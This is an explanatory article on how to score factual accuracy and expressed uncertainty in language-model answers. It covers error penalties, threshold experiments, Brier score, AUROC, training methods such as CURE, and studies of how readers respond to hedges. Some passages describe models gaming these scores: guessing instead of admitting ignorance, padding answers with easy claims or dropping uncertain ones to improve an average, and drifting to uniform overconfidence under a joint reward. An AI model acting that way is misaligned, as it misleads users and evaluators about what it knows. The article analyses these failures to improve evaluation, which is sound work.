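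The size of the penalty for a wrong answer can matter a great deal on this benchmark. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the earlier Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the benchmark's main index and on accuracy, but only 15th on a measure of how often a model answers wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. This can happen if a model knows the answers to all but a few questions and guesses on most of the rest.

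In an invented example, one model gets 80 questions right and 16 wrong and declines 4, while another gets 50 right and 10 wrong and declines 40. The first guesses wrongly on 80% of the questions it can't answer, and the second on only 20%. This guessing is a real fault, but the first model's extra knowledge still gives it the better score as long as the penalty for an error is less than the credit for five correct answers.

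Anthropic has used net scores before. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a page of notes on its earlier Mythos Preview, describes correct minus incorrect answers as the key measure on three question sets answered without web access. Mythos 5.1 is no longer the newest model, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the card for its successor, published in November.

A penalty of 1 for an error implies a threshold of 50%, so a model gains on average by giving any answer that is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong. That is a low standard for many uses, but Ravikumar cites a 2025 index with the same penalty on which only 3 of 36 models scored above zero.

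### Whether models follow a stated price

The right penalty for an error depends on the use, so Kalai and colleagues suggest stating it in the prompt. They tell the model to answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold t, which corresponds to a penalty of t / (1 − t) per error. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. When they tried this with four leading models, all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than a model that always abstained.

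Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the idea in more detail on smaller open models. The main experiments used 12 checkpoints, from four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at three stages of training. The short factual questions came from two public datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA.

Moon compared the effect of the stated threshold with that of a single extra line instructing the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain".

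| Average share of questions declined | t = 0.5 (c = 1) | t = 0.75 (c = 3) | t = 0.9 (c = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and the "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line changed the models' behaviour greatly, while the size of the penalty for errors had almost no effect. Without the line, the models answered slightly more often when the penalty became nine times as large, though they should have answered less often. An evaluator who tested only one threshold, with the line included, could easily conclude from the 91% that the models were following the rule, which would be a mistake.

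Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question when the penalty for an error is low should also decline it when the penalty is higher. Without the extra line, the checkpoints failed to do this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one failed on 40%. The wording of the rule made a bigger difference than the number in it. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the same rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

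The models may have failed because they couldn't judge their own chances of being correct. To test this, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where a model that follows the rule exactly scores 1 and one that ignores the threshold scores 0, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two other models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, so they could use a probability when given one. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

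Applying the threshold outside the model worked better in some conditions. Moon had each model answer every question, asked it separately whether the answer was correct, and used labelled examples to convert its reply into a calibrated probability. A simple program then kept only the answers above the threshold, which were 46%, 17% and 4% of the total as t rose from 0.5 to 0.9. At t = 0.5, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" line. But when the labelled examples came from TriviaQA and the test questions from PopQA, too many wrong answers passed the threshold at t = 0.75, and the method scored worse than abstaining on every question.

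Training helped only partly. A version of OLMo 3 7B trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. But a request for brevity largely undid the caution of both versions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions answered from 1% to over 90% for the first version, and to 93% for the second.

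These results don't establish a limit for the best current models. The largest model Moon tested has 32 billion parameters, and Kalai and colleagues found that leading models responded somewhat to the threshold. In three model families, the larger model also responded more when Moon supplied the probability.

All of this evidence also concerns short answers. The threshold formula still works for long ones because it applies to one claim at a time, and more abstention still doesn't prove that a model is responding to the penalty. But the usual wording of the rule doesn't suit long answers, because the number of claims isn't fixed. Kalai and colleagues' prompt gives 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and zero for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, subtracting 0.75 from each value and multiplying by four gives 1, 0 and −3, so for a fixed set of questions the rule is equivalent to c = 3.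 In a long answer, however, a false claim would score the same under this wording as leaving it out, and each admission of doubt would earn 0.75 points. A prompt for a long answer should state the deduction for errors instead.

An evaluator could test whether a model adjusts its long answers to the penalty for an error by using prompts that are identical except for a stated penalty of 1, 3 or 9. As the penalty rises, the model should make fewer firm claims, and those that remain should be more accurate. Claims that it leaves out at a penalty of 1 should not appear at 9. The evaluator needs several answers at each penalty because the content of long answers also varies by chance.

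### Choosing a price

The easiest way to choose c, the penalty for an error, is to ask how sure the model should be before it makes a claim. If the reader wants only claims that are at least q likely to be right, then c = q / (1 − q). Someone collecting ideas to check later might accept 50%, which gives c = 1. A standard of 95% gives c = 19, and 99% gives c = 99.

The penalty for an error can also be calculated from time or money. If each correct claim saves a researcher 4 minutes and each false one takes 20 minutes to find and fix, the penalty is 5 times the credit for a correct claim, and the model should state anything it is at least 83% sure of.

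Using the same penalty for every error is too crude when some errors are much more serious than others. Suppose one answer about a medicine has 30 supported claims, 3 minor errors and 1 dangerous one, and another has 24 supported claims and 5 minor errors. If each supported claim earns 1 point and each error loses 3, the first answer scores 18 and the second scores 9. If a minor error loses 1 point and a dangerous one loses 20, the first scores 7 and the second scores 19.

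The penalty should also allow for the checker's mistakes. In the audit of VeriScore by Amatya and colleagues, annotators disagreed with 35% of the claims it had rejected. If 35% of rejected claims are really correct, and a correct claim earns 1 point while a true error loses 3, the evaluator should deduct 1.6 points per rejected claim, since 0.35 − 3 × 0.65 = −1.6. Deducting the full 3 would amount to a penalty of about 5 for each real error. When comparing two models, this correction works only if the checker's rejections are wrong equally often for both.

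A higher penalty for errors also increases the effect of every labelling mistake on the score. When the checker wrongly rejects a correct claim, the answer loses the point for that claim and incurs the penalty c, so its score falls by 1 + c. At c = 9, one such mistake lowers answer C's score from 0 to −10.

Reasonable people will choose different values for the penalty c per error, so a report should plot the score over a range of them. With b = 0, each system's score is a straight line that starts at S and falls by N for every unit of c, and two systems' lines cross at the break-even penalty. The chart should also include a flat line at zero for an empty answer. On LongFact, the original Mistral scores best up to a penalty of 2.7, the LoGU version scores best from there to about 10.4, and an empty answer scores best above that. An evaluator who also wants a single headline score should fix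 the penalty before seeing any results, because on this dataset changing it from 2 to 3 changes which system wins.

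## Scoring degrees of confidence, and how readers take them

The combined score counts every uncertain claim the same. "She was probably born in 1974" and "I have no idea when she was born" each add one to U, although the first might be right 70% of the time and the second gives the reader no usable information. An evaluator can distinguish them by attaching a probability p to each claim and scoring how well the probabilities match the facts. Readers who weigh errors differently can then apply their own cut-offs to the same answer.

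The model can state p itself, or the evaluator can estimate it by sampling more answers, as Liu and Cohan did. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that averaging how strongly the sampled answers support a claim worked at least as well as more complicated methods. They also found that scoring separate claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences.

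### Brier score, calibration error and AUROC

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose a model gives a birthplace with 90% confidence and a birth year with 60%, and only the birthplace is right:

Brier score = [(0.9 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)²] / 2 = (0.01 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.185

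The model would have scored 0.5 if it had been 100% confident of both, and 0.025 if it had been 20% confident of the birth year instead of 60%.

Calibration error measures whether claims made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In the usual version, expected calibration error, the evaluator sorts claims into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that is right. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group.

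AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct claims above incorrect ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores get 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

In a hypothetical example, two models each make 100 claims and get 72 right. The first gives 90% confidence to 60 claims, of which 48 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 40, of which 24 are right. The second gives 72% confidence to every claim.

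| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.06 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.198 | 0.202 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The second model has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which claims to check. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) puts more weight on AUROC for this reason. But AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the first model had used 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 60%, its AUROC would still be 0.62, and readers would believe almost everything it wrote. An evaluator therefore needs both AUROC and calibration error.

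The Brier score reflects both, but it also depends heavily on accuracy. A model that states its average accuracy as its confidence in every claim gets a Brier score of accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. This baseline is useful to report next to any Brier score.

### Why the squared difference works

A scoring rule is proper if a model can't raise its expected score by stating a confidence other than its true one. It is strictly proper if stating any other confidence lowers the expected score.

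The Brier score is strictly proper. If a claim has a probability q of being right and the model states p, the expected squared difference is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

Scoring answers by the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better, rewards exaggeration. For a claim that is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.48, while stating 100% gives 0.40. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference, the expected scores are 0.24 and 0.40, so stating the true 60% scores better.

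The log score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −log(p) for a right claim and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one, so it penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising the confidence in a false claim from 90% to 99% increases the Brier penalty by about a fifth but doubles the log penalty.

### From many error prices to one score

The Brier score also follows from the error penalties in the previous section. At a penalty of t / (1 − t), a reader should use a claim only if its probability of being right is at least t. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages the resulting score over all thresholds t from 0 to 1.

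They first rescaled it, because the price of an error grows without limit as t approaches 1. A claim that the reader uses scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and a claim below the threshold scores 2t − 1. (This multiplies the original scores by 2(1 − t) and adds 2t − 1, so the best decision at each threshold stays the same.)

A claim with 80% confidence passes every threshold up to 0.8. Five evenly spaced thresholds are enough to show the result:

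| Threshold (t) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if the claim is right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Score if the claim is wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.64 |

Averaged over every threshold, a claim made with confidence p scores 2p − p² if it is right and −p² if it is wrong. At p = 0.8, those scores are 0.96 and −0.64. In both cases, the score equals the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between confidence and outcome.

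The derivation also shows that the Brier score is less suited to readers who want high certainty. Half of the thresholds are below 0.5, where the penalty for an error is smaller than the reward for a correct claim, and the rescaling reduces both rewards and penalties at high thresholds. An evaluator whose readers want 90% certainty should give high thresholds more weight. Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to both very low and very high thresholds, which produces a form of the log score.

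They first put a random threshold in each training prompt, but the model, Qwen3-4B, barely responded to it, much like the models in Moon's tests. Training the model to state a confidence worked better. On hard mathematics problems, its AUROC for individual solution steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79 in the best version, and its Brier score improved from 0.419 to 0.251.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much better Brier score on the same test, 0.104, but a lower AUROC of 0.72. Its steps were right 89% of the time, so stating 89% confidence for every step would have scored 0.097. Wu and colleagues also attribute the larger models' good Brier scores to accuracy. The small model's Brier score of 0.251 was no better than its own baseline of 0.249, so its only advantage over giving every step the same confidence was that it tended to rank correct steps above incorrect ones.

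### When the model chooses its claims

A model chooses which claims to make in a long answer, so it can improve its average score by adding easy claims or leaving out uncertain ones. Suppose the answer with the birthplace and the birth year also made eight easy claims, such as that Paris is in France, each with 99% confidence. Its Brier score would improve from 0.185 to 0.037, though the answer would tell the reader nothing more about the woman. Leaving out the birth year instead would improve the score to 0.01.

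Adding up the scores instead of averaging them causes the opposite problem. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, a claim stated with honest confidence p adds p² on average, which is never negative. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would add 0.09 points, so a model could raise its total by listing guesses. Confidence scores therefore need an accompanying measure of coverage, preferably recall against a list of expected facts.

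An evaluator can also remove the model's choice of claims by supplying the text. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to put a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence, using a reward based on the log score. In one of its tests, the model writes both the answer and the confidences. In the other, called iterative tagging, the model receives a finished answer and adds only the confidences, so it can't raise its score by choosing easy claims. Iterative tagging makes comparisons between models fair, but it doesn't test how a model balances content and confidence in its own writing.

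An earlier method takes its questions from outside the answer. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model calibrated if its answers let readers make calibrated forecasts. For example, a doctor might read a clinical note that gives condition A a 60% chance, and then estimate the probability of each possible diagnosis. They trained Llama 2 7B to improve the log score of such forecasts on questions from an existing dataset. An answer that avoids the difficult point scores badly because it gives the reader little to base a forecast on, so the measure also reflects coverage to some extent. The trained model was significantly better calibrated than versions trained for factuality, with similar accuracy. The same was true for biographies that weren't in its training.

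Confidence is still harder to get right for single claims than for larger pieces of text. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tests more than 50 models on generated tasks, each with one exact long answer, so a judge's mistakes can't affect the results. Confidence scores often ranked good lines above bad ones, but largely failed to do the same for the smallest units. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy but made the ranking worse. The failure may be milder in ordinary text, such as biographies or explanations, which these tasks don't include.

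### CURE: a confidence for every claim

Liu and Wang's method, CURE, trains a model to list its claims with a confidence for each before it writes the answer. One of their examples, about the Haymarket Riot of 1886, gives 40% confidence to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before, and 95% to the claim that they killed several. The finished answer uses the second claim. In the main experiments, the model writes its answer from the claims with at least 80% confidence and prints the confidence beside each one.

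The reward for accuracy is a sum over the claims, where z is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one:

Reward = Σ(z − 0.6)

A right claim adds 0.4 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. The penalty for a wrong claim is therefore 1.5 times the reward for a right one. The 80% filter implies a stricter penalty of 4 times the reward, and a user can change the filter's threshold without retraining the model.

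Liu and Wang first trained the model to imitate examples in the right format, then used reinforcement learning to push it toward claims that were relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning. Next, they used preference training (DPO) on pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidences, preferring the output whose confidences fitted the facts better. They applied the accuracy reward only after this, and excluded the words and numbers expressing confidence from that update.

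Calibration and accuracy were kept separate because training both together had failed. For each claim, the joint reward added 1 minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. About 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 90%, whether or not the claims were right.

One cause was that most claims became right as training went on, so stating high confidence for every claim was penalized only slightly. If 84% of claims are right, stating 100% for all of them gives a Brier score of 0.16, and stating 84% gives 0.13. The model could gain only 0.03 per claim by lowering its confidence, but about 2 by turning a confident wrong claim into a right one. The other cause was the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares whole answers to the same prompt. Those answers contained different claims, so the differences in reward depended mostly on which claims were right and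 hardly at all on how well the stated confidences matched the claims' accuracy.

The joint reward also outweighed the penalty per claim, assuming that Liu and Wang left it at 0.6. With honest confidence p, a claim's expected reward is p² + 0.4, so even a claim that is almost certainly false would have a positive expected reward.

On FactBench, separate training beat the best joint version mainly on ranking, with an AUROC of 0.667 against 0.621. The two had similar accuracy (84.4% and 83.9%) and calibration error (0.136 and 0.143), and the joint version had a slightly better Brier score (0.188 against 0.195). The evidence for separating the two goals is therefore weaker than the word "failed" suggests, unless ranking matters most.

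The next table gives CURE's main results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The accuracy figures for Chen and colleagues' method come from their own paper. The untrained model's AUROC is based on its word probabilities because its answers included no confidences.

| | Accuracy: Chen and colleagues' method | Accuracy: CURE | AUROC: untrained model | AUROC: CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.541 | 0.667 |
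| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.591 | 0.669 |
| Biographies | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.691 | 0.676 |

Accuracy is higher on all three datasets, and by a wide margin on biographies. But an AUROC of about 0.67 means a wrong claim still has higher confidence than a right one about a third of the time.

The full results for biographies are less encouraging:

| | Untrained model | CURE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.7% | 65.9% |
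| Calibration error | 0.124 | 0.189 |
| Brier score | 0.239 | 0.268 |
| Brier score from always stating the average accuracy (calculated) | 0.248 | 0.225 |
| AUROC | 0.691 | 0.676 |

Training with CURE made many more of the model's claims correct, but every measure of confidence got worse. If the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same claims, the trained model's confidences had a worse Brier score than assigning 66% to every claim would have, while the untrained model's scored slightly better than assigning that model's accuracy to every claim. Showing readers only the claims given at least 80% confidence by the trained model doesn't guarantee that 80% of those claims are correct.

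Liu and Wang attribute the untrained model's better calibration to its low accuracy, which matched its uniformly low confidence. The model's AUROC of 0.691 doesn't fit that explanation, because uniform confidence would score about 0.5. Some of CURE's apparent overconfidence may come from the checker Liu and Wang used, VeriScore, which rejects many claims that its own evidence supports. A model that is rightly confident in those claims will look overconfident.

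Liu and Wang measured recall on a fourth dataset, FactRBench, which lists expected claims for each question. They call CURE's recall competitive with the untrained model's, and in their chart of accuracy against recall, CURE does better than both the untrained model and Chen and colleagues' method at all workable settings. But the accuracy in that chart is an average over the other three datasets, so it doesn't show how much the gain on biographies reduced coverage. Raising the penalty per claim from 0.6 to 1 reduced recall, as expected, since a correct claim then scores 0 and an incorrect one scores −1, so the model scores best by making very few claims.

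### How confident a hedge sounds

Most answers express doubt in words, and the reader has to turn the words into something like a probability. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked paid online workers to rate how confident sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, ignoring whether they were true. Five workers rated each sentence. Some of the published examples:

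| Wording | Range of ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm positive that ..." | 85–95 | 90 |
| Plain statement with no hedge | 70–85 | 78 |
| "The general consensus is that ..." | 60–80 | 70 |
| "I would say ..." | 55–70 | 62 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been ..." | 45–65 | 55 |
| "I cannot confirm ..." | 25–45 | 35 |

The workers didn't take the plain statement as certain, so a scorer that treats every unhedged claim as 100% confident may overstate the confidence it conveys, at least when readers are thinking about tone.

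Readers probably disagree more than these ranges suggest, because Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings but kept only the 12,762 that fell close to the average for the intended level of confidence. The workers had also seen sample ratings, including 60 for "I believe". Tao and colleagues accept that both 30% and 70% are reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a reader who takes the sentence to mean 70% should use the answer, and one who takes it to mean 30% should ignore it.

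An evaluator can convert hedges into rough probabilities and calculate a Brier score. Tao and colleagues trained a small program to do this, and its typical error was about 7 points out of 100 on the ratings they had kept. They then used it to measure how well hedging separated right from wrong answers on SimpleQA for two models that are now old. GPT-5's AUROC was 0.50 with an ordinary prompt and 0.53 with one that told it to hedge if unsure. Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.62 to 0.82.

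### What hedges do to decisions

A hedge is useful only if it changes what readers do, and does so more for wrong claims than for right ones. LoGU's human evaluation couldn't test this because the raters saw highlighting that marked which claims were correct.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how readers take a system's expressed confidence, using recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system that can see the pieces chooses one and places it. The 210 participants read the conversation up to one of the system's messages, judged whether it had chosen the right piece, and said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The system was right about 36% of the time. Each participant saw either one version of the messages or the original messages with a view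 of the board.

| Message | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 36% | 74% |
| Description, with hedges based on the system's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 30% | 65% |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped them a good deal, even without a hedge, because they could compare it with the instruction.

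For the third version, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% with the description alone to 34%. No real system could place its hedges this way, since that requires knowing which moves are wrong.

The fourth version used a signal available to a real system, adding a hedge whenever the system's stated probabilities were spread widely enough over the possible pieces. This flagged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the flagged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which wasn't statistically significant, and acceptance of the flagged right moves fell from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues treat the second drop as descriptive because it rests on only 13 moves.

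These figures give a rough estimate of how much bad placement of hedges matters. In 100 moves with 36 right, the system's own hedges would stop participants from accepting about 4 wrong moves and about 7 right ones, compared with the description alone. Those hedges are worth having only if accepting a wrong move is at least 1.5 times as bad as losing a right one. For hedges placed using the correct answers, accepting a wrong move need only be about 0.13 times as bad.

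Misplaced hedges would do more harm in a more accurate system, because it makes more correct claims that hedging could lead people to reject. If 80 of the 100 moves had been right and participants had reacted at the same rates, the break-even point for the system's own hedges would be about 11. These are only estimates, and the differences in acceptance between the second and fourth versions weren't statistically significant.

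The experiment also suggests that a hedged false claim still does harm. Participants accepted 34% of the wrong moves that carried a perfectly placed hedge, more than half the rate without it. A score that gives a wrong "probably 1974" the same credit as "I don't know when she was born" doesn't account for this harm, since only the first gives the reader a wrong date to repeat. Participants also accepted hedged right moves at a little over half the unhedged rate. If readers discounted every hedged claim by the same proportion, a claim too doubtful to state firmly would be better left out than hedged. A hedge is useful when it leads someone to check the claim, or when readers who differ in how much an error would harm them treat it differently.

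Judging a move in a puzzle is much simpler than reading a page of text. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied long answers, but it compared two ways of displaying doubt and had no version that displayed none. Eighteen people each checked two answers, with up to five checks per answer. One version labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other gave a ranked list of specific doubtful details and relations and explained what might be wrong with them.

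People used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on points that contained no error when they had sentence labels, compared with 0.13 when they had the ranked list. They also finished faster with the list, in 22 minutes instead of 29. The same scoring method produced the sentence labels and the doubts about individual facts, so much of the gain probably came from naming and ranking the doubtful details. People's accuracy in judging the claims they checked didn't improve significantly (72.5% against 62.5%), though a study of 18 people could easily miss a real difference.

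The ranked list also made some people less careful with the rest of the text. One participant hadn't read the unmarked parts closely, and another said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that the system hadn't marked. Such readers treat an unhedged claim as correct. In the puzzle experiment, participants also accepted slightly more of the errors that the system had failed to hedge (62% against 56%), though that difference may be noise. A model that hedges some of its claims therefore needs high accuracy on the rest, which FA measures.
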